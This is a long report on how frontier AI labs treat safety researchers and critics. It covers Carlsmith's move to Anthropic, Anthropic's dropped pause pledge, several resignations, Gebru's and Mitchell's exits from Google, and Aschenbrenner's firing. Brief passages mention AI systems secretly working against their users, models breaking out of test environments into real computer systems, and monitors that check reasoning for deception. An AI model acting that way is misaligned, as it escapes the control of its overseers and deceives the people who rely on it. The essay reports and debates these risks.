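The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is a better test because he criticised Anthropic itself. In autumn 2025 he announced that he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to help Anthropic write the document, sometimes called a constitution or model spec, that sets out how its model Claude should think and behave. He had worked at Open Philanthropy full-time since 2019 and eventually led a team that studied the stakes of advanced AI.

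In the post announcing the move, he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no exact figure or date, so the estimate could mean anything from 10% to 99%. He also thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic itself would cause, or play an important part in causing, human extinction or a permanent loss of control. He believed the good intentions of its leaders and staff did not remove this risk, because the company faces the same competitive pressures as other labs.

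His pessimism came partly from having looked hard for a solution. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, and he summarised it as either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. Luck would mean that people can control superintelligence without first making rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, researchers would have to use weaker AI systems to make those advances for them, and he saw several problems with this:

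- People would have little experience with the systems doing the research, and would find it increasingly hard to check their work.
- Some of the systems might be working against their users.
- Researchers could not learn by trial and error from a failure that ended civilisation.
- Everyone would be in a hurry, because companies and countries would be competing.

Carlsmith concluded that the benefits of superintelligence did not justify the risk for any developer, including Anthropic. He thought that the only viable defence of building it was that somebody else would do so anyway, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He favoured what he calls "capability restraint", meaning coordination and enforcement to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely.

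Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should leave the race and turn to advocacy, or to alignment research that it gives away, and he wished he were more confident that it would. He did not say that it should shut down on its own. A reader asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried. Another replied that, as of November 2024, a trust controlled three of the five board seats, so investors alone could not dismiss him, though a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first. The reply was not a legal opinion, but the possibility that shareholders could change the trust is a real obstacle to Anthropic leaving the race.

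So his view conflicts with Anthropic's business less than it first appears to. He would ban all companies from building superintelligence, but he thinks that as long as there is no such ban, the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it. He expected to disagree with his colleagues mostly about emphasis. He was substantially more worried about misalignment than he believed the typical Anthropic leader or employee was, and he thought he might have pushed harder for regulation.

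Carlsmith had written publicly about the danger for years, so Anthropic could easily have known what he feared when it recruited him. His harshest criticism of the company came after he had accepted the job, but he sent the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it and still expected to start in mid-November. This is stronger evidence of tolerance than Tsimerman's case, since Tsimerman had not said that OpenAI might help to end humanity. An applicant who had publicly told Anthropic to stop building frontier AI, whatever its rivals did, would have been a harder test of that tolerance.

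### What he expected to be free to say

Carlsmith worried that the job would restrict what he could say publicly, and he settled the terms before starting. Anthropic must approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also agreed to keep the communications staff informally updated on his plans.

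These terms are generous for a company employee, but they give Anthropic control over what he says about the things he sees while helping to shape Claude, the subject on which outsiders would most want his opinion. He also expected informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time to limit his public writing. If he could not do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

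Money can also keep people from speaking out. Carlsmith planned to arrange his life so he could afford to quit and would not suffer much if Anthropic's shares fell. He acknowledged some risk remained. He did not promise to defend the company or to speak up every time he disagreed with it.

### Would his work need a lab?

People who think AI is dangerous and join a lab anyway usually give some combination of three reasons: they can do better safety work with the lab's models, they can influence the company from inside, and someone worse will take the job if they refuse it. Carlsmith relied mainly on the first two.

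Access was essential for his job, since an outsider can only criticise Claude's constitution, not rewrite it. He also wanted to see how his rather abstract ideas about alignment would work in practice and what they were missing. 80,000 Hours similarly says that people who write a lab's safety procedures do better work when they can talk to those who will use them.

Remmelt Ellen, who complained to 80,000 Hours about its advertising of jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks this kind of reasoning ignores how AI labs differ from other manufacturers. He argues that engineers in established industries make a machine safe by first deciding narrowly what it is for, where it will operate and who will use it. AI labs want systems that everyone can use for everything, which leaves safety researchers hoping that a general fix exists. Ellen would welcome staff who narrowed what the systems are for, but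 he doubts that the leaders would let them. He describes the role of researchers who cannot keep up with the company's growth as close to "ceremonial".

Training a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, as OpenAI did with Astra, prevents real harm, so "ceremonial" is too strong. But the same safeguards helped OpenAI release a more dangerous model. Safety work can therefore achieve its aims and still bring the next system closer, and this version of Ellen's objection is harder to answer. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but admits that people in the field disagree about which research does.

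Carlsmith raised another objection, which applies to his own job. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. It is difficult to build a system that obeys even an instruction as easy to write as "do not take over the world."

He gave this some weight but had several answers. A system might obey its instructions and still cause a disaster, as when King Midas got his wish and everything he touched turned to gold. The line between obeying and disobeying may be blurred. The instructions also affect other dangers, such as a person using AI to seize power. These answers show that the work is worth doing, but not that it addresses the largest part of the risk he fears.

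### Can one person change a lab?

As Carlsmith pointed out, labs can set a good example in testing for danger, publish convincing evidence of it and support regulation, each of which could help restrain the whole industry. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within about a year, apparently in response.

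Someone who replied to Ellen suggested a more modest kind of influence. This person thought the engineers who make models more capable would probably take safety more seriously if they had lunch every day with a worried colleague. Ellen answered that such conversations achieve little unless somebody eventually resists or exposes what the company is doing, and he asked when that would happen if not now.

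He also accused labs of using alignment work as advertising, to attract idealistic engineers and fend off stricter laws. This charge is known as safetywashing, and Anthropic is more vulnerable to it than Meta or xAI because more of its reputation depends on safety. Carlsmith partly anticipated it by publishing a blunt account of what he was and wasn't endorsing by joining the company.

80,000 Hours advises people not to take a job mainly to change a lab's culture, because working there may change them instead. Their friends will work there, their shares will be worth more if they stay, and most of their colleagues will believe in what the company is doing. Carlsmith was glad that he had published his main opinions before joining, because readers could later see whether those opinions had changed. He would not promise to keep them, because his colleagues might turn out to be right.

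He said less in reply to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety. If most of the experts work for one company, they may begin to think alike, and their friends elsewhere may hesitate to criticise it. He thought his own job was a good enough opportunity to justify those risks.

### Would someone worse take the job?

80,000 Hours argues that refusing a job at a frontier lab can make a difference, even though many people apply. A lab usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably do it less well, and would therefore do less harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, in which case one more willing applicant means more work gets done.

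A researcher who says that her replacement would have done any harm she does must also admit that her replacement would have done most of the good. Suppose an applicant's safety work would reduce risk by 10 units and the next candidate's would reduce it by 8. By taking the job, she adds only 2 units. The argument for taking the job is strongest where the next candidate would care much less about safety, which is plausible for a manager who decides on releases and less so for an alignment post that attracts only people worried about safety.

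Carlsmith applied a version of this reasoning to the company as a whole. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. Years earlier, in a passage that Ellen quoted, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, had objected that such a judgement depends on trusting Anthropic's leaders. Without that trust, Habryka wrote, the company is just another player in an arms race.

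Nobody can settle this by observing what would have happened without Anthropic. Carlsmith added that he might work there even if the company did more harm than good overall, provided his own work did good. He gave Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez as examples of people whose safety work at Anthropic seemed worthwhile to him. This reasoning makes his decision depend less on trusting the company, but an employee also helps the employer succeed, and that effect is hard to separate from the good the employee's own work does.

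80,000 Hours advises applicants to judge a lab by decisions that involve sacrifice rather than by what its staff say. Anthropic's safety promise that involved the greatest sacrifice was to stop developing its models if it could not make them safe enough.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The central idea was that safeguards should match the risk, so a more powerful model would need stronger ones. Anthropic would pause if it lacked the safeguards a model required.

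On 24 February 2026 a rewritten policy took effect without that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with TIME. The blog Daily AI Bites quotes him as saying "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He saw no sense in binding only Anthropic while competitors were "blazing ahead".

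Kaplan's argument has some merit. If Anthropic had stopped while every other lab continued, companies it considers less careful would probably have built equally dangerous models slightly later. Carlsmith had also rejected a unilateral shutdown. But Anthropic already knew it had serious competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead also gives the least protection when the race is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

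The change also weakens the best example of influence from inside. Even if Anthropic's policy led other labs to write their own, Anthropic could still rewrite its policy when it became inconvenient. OpenAI has a worse reputation for safety but ended up with the stricter rule on this point. It kept a commitment to pause in its framework, and six months later it paused work on Astra.

Kaplan is one of Anthropic's leaders, and his interview does not establish what the safety staff advised. Some may have written the new version or welcomed it, since a researcher can sincerely believe that a rule nobody would follow is worse than none. Others may have objected without success. Minutes of the discussions, or a dated account from a participant, would show whether Anthropic overruled its own experts.

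### Sharma's letter

Daily AI Bites presents Mrinank Sharma's resignation as an expert's protest against the policy rewrite. Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February, about two weeks before the new policy appeared. He could have known it was coming, but the blog gives no evidence that he did, or that he left because of it.

Sharma has a doctorate in machine learning from Oxford and joined Anthropic in August 2023, according to The American Bazaar. He worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. In his resignation letter he warned that "the world is in peril", and not only from AI. He wrote that people's wisdom had to grow as fast as their power to affect the world. He planned to study poetry and practise "courageous speech".

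In the part of the letter that bears most directly on Anthropic, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern his actions, and that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Gizmodo took this as a hint that Anthropic might not deserve its good image, and had received no reply from the company when it published its report.

That is a reasonable reading, but the complaint is too general to check. Sharma didn't describe anything that other employees could confirm or deny, such as a test that managers cut short or a warning that they ignored. He also saw the problem in himself and in society, and he was proud of his work on safeguards. The letter is good evidence that a senior safety researcher felt pressure to compromise, but only weak evidence that Anthropic compromised.

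### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was much more direct when he resigned on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes him as a 27-year-old pretraining researcher. He was not on the safety staff and worked on the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

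Coxon's job makes his decision easier to understand. 80,000 Hours regards work on larger models as the kind most likely to speed up dangerous AI. Carlsmith and Hubinger could believe that their safety work outweighed their contribution to the AI race, but Coxon had much less safety work to weigh against his.

He had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his Wall Street Journal interview. He thought the company's efforts were sincere but that sincerity was not enough, because the staff understood the danger and raced anyway, believing that nobody else would act responsibly. He called entering that race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat).

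Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls Coxon a whistleblower, which is misleading because he revealed no misconduct. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared it would have to, because companies under pressure cut corners when overseeing their models. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have had little chance to see how it handled a difficult decision.

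He gave up all his Anthropic shares by leaving two months early, because employees must stay six months before they own any. The OpenAI shares he still holds are an unlikely motive, because he accused OpenAI too and thought many people there had not properly understood the stakes.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. A spokesperson later said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM describes as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. This was a poor answer to Coxon's worry about what competition would do to Anthropic, since competition had led the company, seven months earlier, to remove its pledge to pause.

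### The colleagues who agreed with him

Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic gave franker answers. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right and that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

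Samuel Marks, who had criticised xAI over Grok 4, leads another of Anthropic's safety teams. Speaking for himself, he wrote that senior employees at AI developers were more concerned than junior ones, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He thought researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them.

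Their posts are strong evidence that Anthropic employs people who speak openly about extreme risk. They also confirm much of what Carlsmith had written a year earlier, including the lack of an adequate plan. But both men were established employees when they posted, and neither called on Anthropic to stop building frontier AI.

Hubinger's statement is compatible with Anthropic's official assessment. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* says that a company report released on 14 August rated as low the risk that the models it covered would cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Anthropic based this rating partly on the models being unlikely to be capable enough. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* notes that Hubinger agreed that current models do not threaten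 extinction. But the argument from limited capability becomes less reassuring as models get stronger. Anthropic's report also covered information only up to 15 July, about two weeks before the company disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

Anthropic's leaders had moved some way towards Coxon's position before he left. Amodei and Kaplan signed a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs supported it. The signatories thought society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, and warned that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. Coxon likewise believed that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

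They disagreed about what to do until then. Anthropic kept training models while asking for coordination, and Hubinger stayed to work on the problem he had just described as unsolved. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, left the industry and urged other researchers to demand different conditions. Carlsmith had taken a position between them when he joined. He wanted the restraint but accepted the job, and said that if he came to think this was a mistake, he would admit it and leave.

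## Google: the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and what followed

Before Carlsmith started at Anthropic, he settled which of his writings the company could block. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 because of a dispute over the same question. Less than three months later, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led its Ethical AI team with Gebru. The two cases became a standard warning about what happens to AI researchers who criticise their employer.

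### A critic whom Google recruited

Gebru was already well known when she joined Google in 2018. Early that year she and Joy Buolamwini, of MIT, had published a study of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software was wrong about dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time but almost always right about white men, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru had also co-founded Black in AI, which supports Black researchers in the field.

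So Google recruited someone who had publicly shown that AI companies were selling biased products, though Google was not one of the companies she had criticised. The study tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and Gebru was working at Microsoft's research laboratory when it came out.

At Google, Gebru helped build a team that other researchers envied for its critical work, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the company had approved dozens of papers by her and the colleagues involved in the later dispute.

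### "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Gebru, several Google colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The title compares a language model to a parrot that strings words together by probability without knowing what they mean. Bender gave the draft to MIT Technology Review, which describes four main risks:

- Cost. Training large models takes a lot of electricity. The draft drew on a 2019 study, which estimated that training a version of BERT, Google's language model, produced about as much carbon dioxide as a return flight between New York and San Francisco. Rich organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change does the most harm to marginalised communities.
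- Data. The models learn from so much text that nobody can check it all for racist and sexist language. They also reflect the habits of the richest countries, because people with less internet access write less of the text.
- Research effort. Companies can make money from models that manipulate language well, so less work goes into systems that might understand it or that could learn from small, carefully chosen collections of text.
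- Illusions of meaning. Fluent text can easily fool people, for example about an election. Mistakes can be dangerous too. In 2017 Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest.

Google had invented the transformer, the design behind large language models, and had made one such model, BERT, part of its search engine. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asked whether language models could be too big, and so questioned both a Google product and the direction of the company's research.

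Dean told staff that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", such as work on making models more efficient and less biased. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some of this work, but argued that it was not enough. Dean may have been right that some studies were missing, but the authors could have added them, and Bender said she was open to suggestions. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean's objection would have justified asking for a revision, but it doesn't explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn.

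### The review and the two emails

Gebru described the review in an email to colleagues that Platformer published. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers. In two months, the staff had asked her for updates but given no comments. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at short notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. She could hear the objections only when her manager read them aloud from a confidential document, and nobody would tell her who had written them.

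Dean said that Google requires two weeks for such a review but received the paper one day before the deadline, and that somebody then approved it without waiting for the reviewers. According to Information Age, protesting employees also said that the paper had passed internal approval, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether that approval was proper. Both accounts may be accurate, since Gebru could have consulted colleagues for months and still submitted the paper for formal review too late.

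Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or take her name off it, according to Vice. She offered to remove her name if Google met certain conditions, including explaining how it had reviewed the paper. If it refused, she would agree on a date for leaving. She also described the review in an email to an internal list for women and their allies at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories. In it she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices", told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because she said they made no difference, and suggested looking for ways to pressure the company from outside.

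Google rejected Gebru's conditions and said it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Megan Kacholia, a vice-president who supervised her, wrote that it was immediate because parts of Gebru's email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*. Gebru answered on Twitter that she had not resigned. Vice reported that her own manager, Samy Bengio, also knew of no resignation.

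Gebru had offered to leave, but only after a discussion that never took place. Google chose her departure date alone and cut off her email account while she was on holiday. "Fired" is therefore more accurate than "resigned", though her ultimatum gave Google the opportunity to dismiss her. Managers can reject an ultimatum without punishing anyone's opinion, but Google could have rejected this one and still negotiated the date.

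More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest. AI News (2021) reported that some prominent AI experts had left the company by February.

### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell, who had founded the Ethical AI team, defended Gebru in public. In January 2021 Google locked her out of her company account after she had reportedly used a program to search her emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google fired her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

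This reason concerns Mitchell's conduct rather than her opinions, and a company can have good grounds to dismiss someone who copies private data. But if she was collecting evidence against Google, her rule-breaking is hard to separate from her criticism. It would help to know which files she moved and how Google treated employees who moved similar files for other reasons.

The paper on stochastic parrots came out in March, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Two years earlier, she and Gebru had helped write the paper that proposed model cards, the reports that xAI was criticized for not publishing when it released Grok 4. They did that work at Google, and it has probably changed the industry's habits more than the stochastic parrots paper, which Google tried to stop.

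### From hiring to publication

Google had accepted Gebru's opinions when it hired her and for two years afterwards. The paper was different because its authors included Google employees and it criticised a kind of model on which Google was building its business. A regulator could have quoted it as Google's own admission. When Google hired a critic of other companies' products, it had not necessarily agreed to let her criticise its own in its name. Gebru saw nothing strange in writing such a paper. She told Bloomberg that her team was called Ethical AI, so "of course we are going to be writing about problems in AI" (Fortune, 2020).

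Companies don't always react as Google did. Gebru was working at Microsoft when she published a damaging finding about its face software. One possible reason for the difference is that engineers could make that software more accurate without giving it up, whereas "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" questioned whether Google should be building ever larger models at all.

Gebru's departure may have had causes besides the paper. In her email, she recalled that a year earlier she and a colleague had hired lawyers who threatened to sue Google. She also criticized Google's record on hiring women. The company may have wanted to get rid of a manager who was in conflict with it over several issues.

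### Are warnings about extinction easier to accept?

AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and poor conditions for the workers who label data. Researchers on extreme risk try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from ethics conferences with 1,780 on safety. They used a language model to grade how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed about 95% of the papers as disengaged and only 32 as trying to discredit the other side. So the two groups mostly ignore each other in print, although both worry about transparency, results that nobody can reproduce, and weak governance.

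Companies may find extreme risk an easier subject than harm from their current products. Researchers can warn that AI might one day kill everyone without accusing any particular company, and the warning implies that the technology is powerful, which may appeal to investors. But if researchers say that a product on sale today treats Black women worse than white men, journalists can check the claim and customers can sue.

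But an ethics researcher who finds such a fault also helps the company fix it, while a safety researcher who wants all training to stop asks the company to give up much more. Devin Kim's case at xAI fits either theory, because he says he reported both that Grok discriminated by race and that it could help people make biological weapons. A critic's field probably matters less than how much she wants the company to give up.

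### Rules on publishing research

Google's managers wanted to change other papers besides Gebru's. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review that year for papers on "sensitive topics", and that in at least three cases managers had asked authors not to present Google's technology in a negative light.

In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the combined lab had made publishing harder, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo serves an ordinary commercial aim, keeping useful ideas from competitors, but managers can use the same power to hold back papers that would embarrass the company.

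Google researchers still publish some work on contentious subjects. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, lists Google DeepMind as one of her employers on the 2026 paper about ethics and safety, though that paper doesn't criticise a Google product.

### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

In 2026 Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop the company from selling AI to the American military without firm limits. Google's 2018 principles had ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 the company removed those prohibitions in a post co-written by Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the main test had always been whether benefits substantially outweighed risks. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, replies that a principle is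 a commitment people make in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later.

When the Pentagon demanded that AI suppliers accept "all lawful" uses, Turner attacked the idea in an internal discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He also organised a petition to Dean, which gathered about 250 signatures. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon after refusing to drop its own limits on use. Google itself filed no brief, so they were publicly going beyond their employer's position. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, the researchers' signatures on the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google.

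Turner also spent part of his holiday drafting 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate them, but Turner never received an assessment. In late April the press reported that Google had signed a contract with the Pentagon. The contract says the Pentagon "should not" use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions.

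Turner left in June, according to Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. His account is one-sided, and he admits readers can't verify the private conversations he describes, but he doesn't claim Google punished him. Gebru had also complained on an internal list, so Google may have become more tolerant, or may have held her to a stricter standard because she was a manager. Turner also avoided reporters while he worked there and published his essay only after leaving.

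Internal objections can still succeed at Google. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to control swarms of drones by voice. Google officially cited a lack of resources, according to Bloomberg's report on the company's records.

Turner's complaint also connects ethics with extreme risk. DeepMind's safety framework discusses checking a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Turner expects that nobody trained to do this will be monitoring the model in a sealed military data centre. If he is right, the contract he opposed because of weapons and surveillance also makes it harder to notice a system acting against its users.

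Dean left Google in August to start a company. Turner welcomed this but acknowledged that no public information connected it with the contract.

### DeepMind's safety teams in late 2026

Google has repeatedly moved its safety staff between divisions. In 2022 it moved RESIN, an ethics-review team, into its global affairs division. Some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its customers, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. In April 2024 Google moved the responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it explained in *Building for our AI future*.

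The latest change went the other way. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people who work on AI responsibility would move in early September from DeepMind to global affairs, which also handles lobbying. Employees worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they feared losing access. Google's own argument from 2024 supports the worry about spotting risks, since the move takes the team further from the people who build the models. OpenAI had just done the opposite by putting its safety staff under a research executive, which also raised doubts about independence.

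DeepMind was also losing some of its independence from Google. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August, after what Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) calls a groundswell of pushback from employees. Three unnamed engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California. Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in November that "being at the frontier is priority zero", according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). He also promised to keep people in charge of AI that helps improve AI, because of the danger of losing control.

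DeepMind has a separate team for the safety of AGI, and two of its former members issued warnings in September. Bilal Chughtai wrote that AI could kill everyone, and wanted companies to slow down and coordinate on a pace society could absorb. Josh Engels posted his warning three weeks after leaving to join METR, according to DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'*. He had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He feared that companies would let AI systems build their successors before anyone knew how to do that safely, according to Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*.

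Neither man is reported to have accused Google of silencing him. But both posted these warnings after leaving, so the posts don't show what Google would have let them say as employees. Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google in 2023 so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company.

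## Applicants and staff who speak against their employer

Hinton resigned from Google before he warned the public about AI. People who speak out while working at a lab or applying to one take a bigger risk, and how the lab responds is better evidence of how much criticism it tolerates. Employees' cases are much easier to find than applicants'. Hendrycks, Carlsmith, Song and Tsimerman all got offers, and Gebru and Mitchell lost jobs they already had.

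### How a lab could turn a critic away

A lab's recruiter may look up an applicant, dislike her opinions and drop the application. An interviewer may mark her down for "fit", or a manager may prefer another finalist. The reason is hardest to hide if the lab withdraws an offer, because it has already decided that she is good enough.

Labs ask applicants about their values. OpenAI's interview guide lists agreement with the company's mission and values as a criterion for every role, and Anthropic asks on its application form why the applicant wants to work there. These questions don't necessarily screen out pessimists. Someone frightened of AGI can honestly support OpenAI's mission, which is to make AGI benefit everyone. But someone who thinks no company should build AGI would have to choose between giving a misleading answer and probably being rejected.

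Researchers have measured discrimination over opinions in other industries by sending employers fictitious job applications. Gift and Gift (2015), in *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, sent 1,200 résumés to employers in a liberal county in California and a conservative one in Texas. Some résumés mentioned work for a political party. Applicants who had worked for the locally unpopular party got fewer replies than those who mentioned no party. Acquisti and Fong (2020), in *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, showed applicants' religion only on social media profiles, which employers had to search for. In the more Republican parts of the country, employers called back a Muslim applicant less often than a Christian one, although most employers apparently never looked at the profiles.

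Some employers do reject people for what they believe, but it would be hard to test a frontier lab for this with fictitious applicants. Few people do alignment research, so a hiring manager would soon notice that a promising candidate had no papers and that nobody had met her. A lab could test itself by removing applicants' public statements from the files of half its interviewers, leaving them in for the other half, and comparing the scores.

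Rejected applicants have sued Google for alleged political discrimination, though not over their views on AI safety. In 2017 Google fired James Damore, an engineer, for a memo arguing that biological differences partly explain why fewer women work in technology. He sued in January 2018, and several men whom Google had rejected joined the case, claiming that the company discriminated against conservatives. In June 2019 a California judge let the applicants' claims proceed. All the plaintiffs dropped the suit a year later on confidential terms, so no court decided whether Google had rejected applicants for their politics.

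People can stay silent for fear of losing their careers even when no company has threatened them. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company on X for sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had opposed it. He wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career. OpenAI kept him on. It disbanded his team a few months later, which may well have been the routine reorganisation the company described. But if a senior employee thought a mild public complaint was risky, junior researchers probably did too.

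### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner gave his account of the firing that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important research secrets. The managers who read it mostly called it helpful. After a serious security incident, he sent it to members of the board. He said that this angered the leadership and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

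The alleged leak concerned another document, a set of ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said colleagues did this all the time, and that he had checked it for sensitive material and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

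An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. OpenAI also disputed his description of its security. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum early in 2023. OpenAI said it had dealt with that breach and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined, whereas he said the incident that prompted him to go to the board came a few weeks after his memo. They may be describing different incidents; if not, one account has the dates wrong.

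Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he sent a document to outsiders, which gives the company a legitimate reason to discipline him. The line about 2027 seems a poor reason to fire him, because OpenAI had publicly given its Superalignment team four years from July 2023 to solve its problem. How OpenAI treated other employees who shared drafts would be better evidence of why it fired him. If dozens did so and kept their jobs, the leak was probably a pretext. If the company usually fired people for it, his memo may have made little difference.

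His case is weak evidence of how companies treat contrary public views, since he had raised his concerns privately and nobody at OpenAI publicly favoured weak security. He published *Situational Awareness*, the essay on superintelligence that made him famous, only after he had left. But he said that before he was fired, a company lawyer asked what he thought about AGI, whether the government should be involved in it, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. If so, OpenAI was investigating his opinions and loyalty as well as a leak. He had not signed the November 2023 letter in which nearly all of OpenAI's staff demanded that the board bring back Altman.

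Companies can use confidentiality against almost any employee who talks about work. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on xAI's human data team, posted his personal ranking of AI models for writing code, including Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released. According to Windows Central, he said the company told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. Musk had already mentioned Grok 3 in public, so the post revealed very little. De Kraker was not on the safety staff and had not raised any warnings. If xAI reacted as he described, an employee with a serious complaint would have had good reason to keep it off social media.

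### Equity in exchange for silence

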